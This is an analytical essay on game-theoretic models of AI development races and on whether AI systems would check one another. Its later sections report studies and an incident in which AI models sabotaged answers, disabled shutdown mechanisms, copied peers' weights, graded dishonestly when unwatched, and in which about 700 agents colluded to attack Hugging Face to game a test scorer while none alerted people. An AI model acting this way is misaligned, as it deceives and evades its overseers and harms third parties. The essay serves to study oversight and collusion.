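*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

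A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. If μ is 10, it can make up for only a tenth of that gap.

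Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* if the AI works, which has probability *s*, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

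Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. When μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. An extra team makes the race more dangerous because it lowers every other team's chance of winning, so each team has less to lose by taking risks, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five. A single team has no rivals to beat and takes every precaution.

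### What the teams know about one another

A follower closing in on a leader usually has some idea of how far behind it is. In a second version of the model, every team knows its own capability and that of every other team. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up.

If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own at least Δ lower, which gives its AI at most an *s* − Δ chance of success. If it gives way instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Giving way is at least as good as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e* and the runner-up doesn't try to overtake.

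At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance, and no lead makes disaster certain. Only the size of the gap matters, not whether the follower has sped up or an embargo has slowed the leader. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can take every precaution as long as its lead is at least 0.5, so followers could close part of a larger gap without adding any danger.

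In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster under each assumption, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

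The risk here is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they are, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if skill matters enough, since the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

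The finding that openness is dangerous seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. The results differ because their firms move repeatedly, whereas each team in the older model chooses its level of safety once. A team that cannot respond to its rivals can use knowledge of their capabilities only to judge how hard it has to compete. A firm that can respond will speed up when it sees a rival speeding up, and the rival is deterred because it expects this. Both results support using inspectors who report whether a company is keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how close it is to its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

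Two of the model's assumptions overstate the benefit of a large lead. First, it assumes the leader spends its whole lead on safety because it gains nothing by finishing early, while a real company would also want the revenue. Second, it assumes only the winner can cause a disaster, which also makes races with many teams look safer than they are. If each of three developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 per cent.

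### More developers, and more resources for each

In the older model, each team has a fixed capability and can give up some of its score for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

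They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some company heads warn of disaster and build AI anyway, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

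Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, but with many firms they make the outcome more dangerous. A chip embargo could therefore backfire if only a few developers were racing and all of them responded to the shortage by cutting safety. However, this result applies when every firm's resources change, so an embargo against the leader alone could work differently.

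Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see possible benefits in merging firms and in a public project that puts safety before speed. Such a project would add a competitor, but it could encourage the others to be more careful. So the number of developers is a poor guide to the danger unless we also know the newest developer's aims.

### Why companies go too fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the reasons for excessive speed and estimates how much each contributes. In the model, three equal companies go through a takeoff that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous,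 but it also makes each stage last longer.

If the three companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's result is how much the outcome changes under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

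To find the causes, Gan works out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent, which compensates for getting the benefits later. A racing company wants a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, made up of three parts:

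- 0.25 for getting the benefits later, as under the common rule.
- 0.5 because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 because a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize from the others.

The contest for the prize and companies' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other, so the share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If nobody could win the prize by being faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement under the common rule. If each company first counted all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per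 cent.

That average depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement on average. The larger cause is then the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on others, so a policy that shared the prize would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Gan's figures also show how a new company at the frontier would change the race. He assumes that the total danger at any speed the companies share is the same with or without the new company, so the differences below come only from the companies' incentives.

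| Companies racing | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 15 months | 81% |

The other two companies would have taken ten months longer if the third had stayed behind. A fourth shortens the takeoff by only about three months, although the companies raise the share of computing power they put into research from 50 per cent to the model's limit of 95 per cent. A fifth changes nothing, because the companies are already at that limit. Gan also tries a version in which each additional company adds its own danger. Companies may then slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

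Requiring companies to do more safety work still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if they keep racing. If each has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the racing companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which requires audits but does not regulate speed, to leave the race about as fast as before.

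One company's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result, in which a company that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what they keep without winning it, and by speeding up if it is comparatively small.

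All of this depends on safety research continuing to reduce the danger. If it doesn't, delay in Gan's model only prolongs the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. The model also fails to reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, and it leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends. Its companies all start at the same level, so it compares races with different numbers of companies but does not simulate one company closing a gap.

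### Racing towards an expected loss

One might hope that a large enough danger would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two rivals are deciding whether to deploy AGI first. With probability π it works and is worth V. If it fails, each of them loses D. Whoever deploys it pays a cost I, and the other receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

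- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a rival goes first or follows, so the choice between them doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). But going first has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a rival there deploys AGI even though its expected payoff is negative.

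Suppose AGI has an even chance of working, deployment costs 10, each side loses 200 in a disaster, and the follower gets none of the prize. The region then covers AGI values from 20 to 220. If AGI is worth 100, whoever deploys it can expect to lose 60, and the other side 100. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20.

If neither of them deployed AGI, both would get zero, which is better than either loss. Tan leaves this option out because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can choose restraint before the race begins, and restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of going first. Danger can therefore deter a developer only if it thinks its rival might stop. In Dung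 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, the choice between racing and restraint also depends on this belief.

Developers that consider themselves more responsible than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. In the example, a developer that gives its own AGI a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's 50 per cent gains an extra 20 by going first. This gain is the difference in probability multiplied by the harm from a disaster, so it grows with how bad the developer thinks a disaster would be. Two developers can each believe they are the more responsible one, and this belief is especially likely among followers who want to overtake a leader they think careless.

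Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region, but only if the split were almost equal. With the numbers above, the follower would need about 48 per cent. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. That would require a court with power over both rivals, and the threat of liability would have to deter them before deployment, because a disaster might leave nobody to collect damages.

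### Catching up by working together

Followers might avoid some of these pressures by pooling their efforts, as the bridge powers' blueprint proposes. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a merger helps because it removes a competitor. When nobody knows anyone's capability and μ and enmity are both 1, merging two of five teams lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent. If all four followers merged, leaving the leader with one rival, the risk would fall to 50 per cent.

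This calculation assumes that the merged team is no more capable than its members were, but a bloc that pools its chips and researchers to catch up hopes to become more capable. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, extends Tan's model to companies that share computing power, data and discoveries. Cooperation makes their systems more valuable, so they deploy them sooner and have less time for safety research. Total expected damage rises even though both partners are better off.

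In Tan's formula, each year of safety research cuts the chance that AGI fails by the same proportion. If the chance is 22 per cent after three years, it is 37 per cent after two. A partnership that saved its members one year, leaving two for research instead of three, would add 15 percentage points to everyone's risk.

Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would bring companies together and charge them a fee equal to the extra damage their cooperation causes. The fees would fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Somebody would have to calculate the fee, and the companies would have to find using the matchmaker cheaper than arranging a deal themselves. The hardest condition is that the research must not also make AI more capable, because if too much of it does, more matchmaking makes matters worse.

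Sharing can also slow a race if it is complete. In Gan's model, companies that publish every discovery immediately all work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, and each company bears in full the danger that its research adds to, so they choose the pace that the common rule would set. In practice, companies publish findings late and withhold some, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

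The two results differ because Kapelko's partners cooperate within a race that continues around them, while Gan's companies have given up every private advantage. A joint project of followers would be closer to Kapelko's case, since its members would share with each other and compete with the leader. It could still reduce the danger if its members would otherwise have raced separately, but it would add a serious competitor if most of them would have stayed out.

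### An experiment with people

These models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

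Unsafe choices also raised the risk that the winner would suffer a setback. The experimenters set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for each race, then multiplied it by the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe. Under a 60 per cent maximum, a player who won after choosing Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study in which language models played the same game, sets out the payoffs. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, tied players split them, and a setback wiped out everything the player had earned. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each finish with 59 points. If one player chose Unsafe in just one round,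 that player would win the whole prize unless a setback occurred. The risk of a setback would be at most 10 per cent, giving an expected total of about 99 points. The game therefore rewards small breaches of restraint very heavily.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more cautious, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions (p = 1 after correction for multiple tests). They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured separately, would be related to their choices, and it was not. In every condition, participants often chose Unsafe.

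The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. These analyses are exploratory, so they are more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them. The table shows results from the two fullest statistical models, one of which also accounts for the participant's first-round choice. A positive coefficient means Unsafe was more likely.

| What came before the choice | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
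|---|---|---|
| Opponent had just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the participant had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

The opponent's behaviour mattered most. Its coefficient of 0.640 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, and the estimate is nearly the same in both models.

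The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this association is only just significant in one model and not significant in the other. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to a small positive number, so being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which is unsurprising since Unsafe is faster.

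The experimenters did not decide who fell behind, so some other difference between participants could have produced the pattern. The game also leaves out the danger an AI race poses to everyone else, because a setback hurts only the winner. The experiment gives some support to the idea that one developer's recklessness encourages another's, but it provides little evidence of how developers would behave if a mistake could kill them all.

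### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, and added races with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Describing the same game in different words, or doing the arithmetic for a model, could also change the model's later choices.

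The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to an opponent's last move or to being behind. In races with three to five players, Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew. The relationship between a model's rank in the race and its choices also depended on the personality the researchers had assigned it.

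Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. The results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the theory assumes players who can work out the payoffs, and a model that cannot do this is not a good test of it.

### One careful leader or several hurried rivals

If catching up makes a disaster more likely, followers might do better to let a careful leader reach AGI first. But an unchecked leader could also be dangerous, because it could use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it might be careless even without competition, and no rival could stop it.

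To compare the two dangers, let *a* be the chance of disaster under a single leader and *b* the chance in a race. Let *h* be the share of the future's value that people lose if the leader avoids disaster but then dominates them. If people lose none of that value in a race that avoids disaster, the race is better when 1 − b is greater than (1 − a)(1 − h).

In Gan's formulas, a company without competitors would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it has no rival to take a prize from and bears all the danger to the industry. The first two rows below follow from this. The third row is for a hypothetical careless leader.

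| Chance of disaster in a race | Chance under one leader | The race is better if domination would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 73% of the future's value |
| 25% | 4% | 22% |
| 25% | 20% | 6% |

The decision therefore depends on how much danger the race adds compared with how bad the leader's rule would be. Someone who thinks racing is extremely dangerous should accept even a rather unpleasant leader, as long as it is careful. But there is little reason to give up the chance of a balance of power if the leader would be nearly as reckless alone as in a race.

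The comparison understates the danger of a race because it leaves out war. Rivals that avoid an accident may still fight each other, and Organski and Moul thought war was most likely when rivals were nearly equal in power. The comparison also understates the danger from a single leader. Gan's single company considers only its own losses, but it judges the danger correctly. A real company could be overconfident, and outsiders would have less chance of discovering the mistake.

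Each follower might win, so followers also compare racing with standing aside. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff from the race in which everyone knows all capabilities as the chance that the winner's AI is safe, multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. If the team and the other followers stand aside for a leader that then takes every precaution, the team gets 1 − e.

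With μ at 1, a team in a two-team race does better by standing aside if enmity is below about 0.7. In a five-team race, that threshold rises to about 0.96, because racing is so dangerous that a team is better off letting even a bitter rival succeed safely. But at full enmity a team always prefers to race, even with four competitors and an 83 per cent chance of disaster.

A leader can influence this choice by making its success less threatening to others. For instance, it could promise them a large share of the gains or a veto over military uses. This would lower their enmity and their reason to race, but only if they believed the leader would keep its promise once nobody could enforce it, which is the difficulty Powell described.

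## Testing whether AI systems would check one another

People may be unable to hold a leading developer to its promises once it has AGI, but other AI systems might be strong enough to do so. Sam Altman hoped for this when he and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world* (2015) reports his argument that humanity can contain Dr Evil, a film villain, because most people are good and can act together. He expected in the same way that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could oppose it if it malfunctioned or Dr Evil got hold of it. He saw sharing OpenAI's work openly as a hedge against that.

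Society can contain criminals because they are a minority and mostly act separately. AI systems may differ in both respects. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws.

### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, made a more careful case for many AI systems in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. This is the problem of estimating how likely a single AGI is to end up in control if somebody builds at least one that seeks power. To show why this matters, they suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will side with humanity, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer.

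Whether a tenth is enough depends on how many friendly AGIs people need. The table shows the chance of having enough, assuming each AGI's values are independent of the others'.

| Number of AGIs | People need 5% to be friendly | People need 20% to be friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

In a large population of AGIs, such as a hundred, the friendly share will almost certainly be close to a tenth. Such a population is very safe if people need only a twentieth of the AGIs to be friendly, but far more dangerous than a single AGI if they need a fifth.

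The AGIs' values would probably not be independent either. Suppose four developers each make five of the 20 AGIs, and AGIs from the same developer share values. The chance that at least one group is friendly is then 34 per cent. That is much lower than the 88 per cent for independent values if people need only one friendly AGI, but higher than the 13 per cent if they need four.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might keep some influence even if most AGIs were unfriendly, as small states do by joining coalitions. But a long war between AGIs could destroy humanity even if people took no part in it. They admit that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AGI might be safer, and they call their preference for many AGIs tentative.

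Their own model suggests that many AGIs may not survive. In it, the first AGI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can, while the second tries to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if preparing its attack takes less time than its lead plus the time the second needs to prepare its defence. If the lead averages 60 days, preparing the attack 6 and preparing the defence 3, the first AGI almost certainly ends up alone. If the lead averages 15 days, preparing the attack 30 and preparing the defence 3, the chance is only 0.3 per cent. The length of the takeoff does not affect the result because the model assumes it is the same for both AGIs. Bostrom, by contrast, expected a slow takeoff to produce several contenders.

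Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect an attack to take less time to prepare than a defence, and less time than the first AGI's lead over the second. Either condition would be enough to leave one AGI in control. Their main example is cyberattack. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the defender fixes the flaw the attacker found. The defender is safe once it has found all ten, so defence may win if both sides spend enough. But if the lead is four months, the second AGI survives only if the first needs more than four months to prepare its attack.

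### People as the deciding vote

Even if people could not defeat a superintelligence, they might decide a contest between two of them. Suppose the two systems have strengths of 50 and 47, and people have a strength of 5. The weaker system wins only if people join it. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, people are essential, so both systems have a reason to offer them something.

People keep this position only while the gap between the two systems is smaller than their own strength. If both systems double in strength every four months and people stay at 5, the gap grows from 3 to more than 5 in about three months. After that, the stronger system wins whatever people do. Even before then, people could back the wrong side, as the Tlaxcalans did when they helped Cortés.

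### Making collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can use very capable AI systems safely by keeping them from colluding. He would have different systems check one another's work, give them limited tasks and memories, and reward them for finding faults. A deception then fails if any one system exposes it, and no system can predict with certainty that the others won't.

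If ten reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden fault and act independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one exposes it. But if they are copies of one model reading the same material, they may all reach the same answer, in which case the chance is still 20 per cent. Using AI systems to check one another also depends on controlling what they remember and whom they can contact. Developers give up much of that control when they let agents work for days with shared tools.

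### Would AI systems side with one another?

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to combine and form a balance of power among themselves that leaves people out. In a Twitter exchange with Adam D'Angelo, a Quora co-founder who sat on OpenAI's board, he argued that superintelligences could perform "logical handshakes", in which each works out how the other reasons and confirms that it will keep a bargain. They could also build new systems that they all trust.

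Such handshakes would solve the problem with promises that Powell described, but only among the AIs, because people could neither give nor check such proof of intentions. Today's models are far from capable of this, since even their developers cannot reliably predict what they will do.

D'Angelo answered that prosecutors and defence lawyers share jargon and deal with one another more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they would not want to even if they could, because they would be worse off and it would violate their values. Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers would not want to, but he said that building even one AGI with such values is the alignment problem, and that without one, a coalition of AGIs would have no reason to protect people.

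Lawyers also oppose each other because a lawyer who secretly helps the other side can lose the client, the fee and the right to practise. Developers can put AI systems in a similar position as long as people control the computers and can tell when a system has deliberately done a bad job. Yudkowsky has the better argument about systems that people can no longer punish.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees gain nothing from rivalry among humans. Countries compete fiercely, but none needs chimpanzees as allies. Small states do better because they can offer bases, votes or soldiers. People would have something to offer while AI systems relied on them for electricity, chips and repairs, but would lose that advantage as robots took over the work.

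AI systems could also fail in the same ways without any bargain between them, because developers train their models on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. A follower that distils the leader's model may also copy its blind spots. Distillation would then help the follower catch up while making its systems less useful as a check on the leader's.

### What an evaluator should look for

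These arguments suggest four things to look for in a group of AI systems that are supposed to check one another:

- **Different origins.** The systems come from different developers, with different training data and methods, and none is a distilled copy of another.
- **Separate incentives.** Each system does better if it exposes another's misconduct and worse if the misconduct succeeds.
- **Reports.** A system that sees misconduct tells people about it without a prompt, through a channel that works.
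- **Refusal.** A system declines to take part even when its peers are doing so and joining would help with its own task.

An AI system that refuses to take part in misconduct but doesn't report it is a weak check, since the other systems can carry on without it. Reports from systems with identical training are also less reassuring than they seem, because those systems may all overlook the same kinds of misconduct.

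### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Song and colleagues tested eight models from three American and three Chinese developers. All eight acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. The models deliberately introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to be obedient, and copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location.

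Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes one set-up in which a model had to grade its peers. It sometimes pretended to grade them accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, then altered the scores or secretly saved a peer's weights when it thought they weren't. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting a peer. The models had simply received a task and read documents they found along the way. This result should worry evaluators who hope AI systems will report one another's misconduct, because the grader's job was, in effect, to check the other models.

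*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the core experiments with five of the models and also found the behaviour. Models were more protective of a peer they had worked well with before. The replication added a comparison between an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal, and found no significant difference in how the models treated them. This looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty among machines, so it is poor evidence that AI systems would form a coalition that excludes people. But an AI monitor that covers for its colleagues is unreliable whatever its motive. Within one family of Qwen models, the larger ones were generally less protective, though not at every step up in size.

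Models from six developers behaved this way, so the behavior is not a quirk of one company's training. But a balance of power depends on what a model does when its peer belongs to a competitor and its own side would gain by exposing that peer. Rival systems would usually have no history of working well together, so they might protect each other less.

### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides the separate incentives that these experiments lacked. Seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate freely and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. The language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or attack. They kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They were especially likely to betray their neighbours,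 who are natural allies early in the game and competitors later.

The models don't automatically side with one another when they are competing, which counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's prediction. But their behaviour is also discouraging for anyone who wants them to balance against a leader. If two players each independently kept their promises to attack 22 to 40 per cent of the time, both would attack as promised only 5 to 16 per cent of the time. The models were better at keeping promises of neutrality, which helps a leader because it mainly needs its rivals to stay out.

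The models also had different styles of play, much as they did in the race experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash was diplomatic. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 were aggressive, and Kimi K2 changed its behaviour dramatically against stronger opponents. These results don't show whether weaker players combine against a leader. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare how often players attack whoever is closest to winning with how often they attack the same player when it is not ahead. Even then, models that betray one another in a game that rewards betrayal might behave differently elsewhere.

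### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The company meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

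METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face to find out how the program that scored the test worked, so that they could fool it. They expected the program to check their transcripts for cheating. It had no such check, so they could have passed without the attack.

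The agents had little of the trouble that followers have in the joining game, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some agents ruined their own chances to run experiments that would help the others, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little time left. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that the result would save hundreds of others. Within three hours of the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. They often understood very terse messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This is evidence that closely related systems can coordinate well without proofs about each other's reasoning. The agents also made mistakes, such as overwriting one another's work and accidentally impersonating each other.

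Some agents did object, but none raised the alarm with people.

| What agents did | Number that METR describes |
|---|---|
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Declined to take part at all | 1 |
| Vetoed a step that another agent proposed | 1 |
| Held back from a more damaging step but carried on | 1 |
| Considered alerting people | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted people | 0 |

The agent that declined had concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. The agent that issued the veto stopped another from emailing the owner of a dataset under false pretences. But commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum discussion of the report, pointed out that the agent behind the veto had earlier found the stolen login details that the attackers used. It objected to one method while helping with the rest. METR also found a few agents that changed their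 approach slightly on ethical grounds, but concluded that such concerns rarely made much difference.

Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack had not refused to take part. When the attack was at its height, nearly all the agents using the board joined in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent joined. Many knew the attack was outside their instructions. One admitted this, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

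The few agents that thought about reporting gave reasons for not doing so. Some decided that it wasn't their job. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting somebody, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none did. Each agent's real chance was therefore probably lower than 1 in 400, unless METR's search missed a report, but this is a rough estimate because the agents influenced one another. Developers could try giving agents an obvious way to report, since nobody knows how many would have used one.

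The investigation also depended on AI, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. METR analysed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files as a harmless test, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

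METR saw no clear sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out. Sol may have shared the attackers' outlook, or it may have had poor judgement. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model could help distinguish between these explanations. Commenters asked whether METR had been free to do that. They also criticised OpenAI for setting the limits of the investigation and keeping the right to remove non-public information from the report.

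### What one company's agents can show

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. All of them were taking the same test, and helping another agent usually had no downside for them. Because they shared origins and incentives, they were about as likely to collude as any group of AI systems could be. The case shows that a developer cannot rely on copies of a model to police one another. It does not show whether agents from Anthropic or DeepSeek would have joined in, especially if they could have gained by exposing OpenAI's agents.

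The two models may have behaved differently. METR's main set of transcripts from the message board includes 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running Sol. If Sol made up 5 per cent of the 700 attackers, about 35 Sol agents took part, which is nearly 30 per cent of the Sol agents on the board, compared with about 60 per cent for the research model. The percentages are rounded, and a larger share of the Sol agents may have stopped running before the attack began, so the difference could easily be an accident, but it is the only hint in the data of how much a difference between models might matter.

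Training could explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from unknown senders as instructions. METR reports that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, so OpenAI's agents are not the only ones that seek out others. But agents that talk to others from the same company might not cooperate with a competitor's.

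Agents on the board accepted newcomers almost immediately, and they didn't start signing their messages to prove who they were until 13 July, after the main attack. An independent monitor that joined on the first evening could have warned people more than two days before the attack began. This supports Drexler's idea of mixing different systems, at least while colluding agents are this careless about whom they trust.

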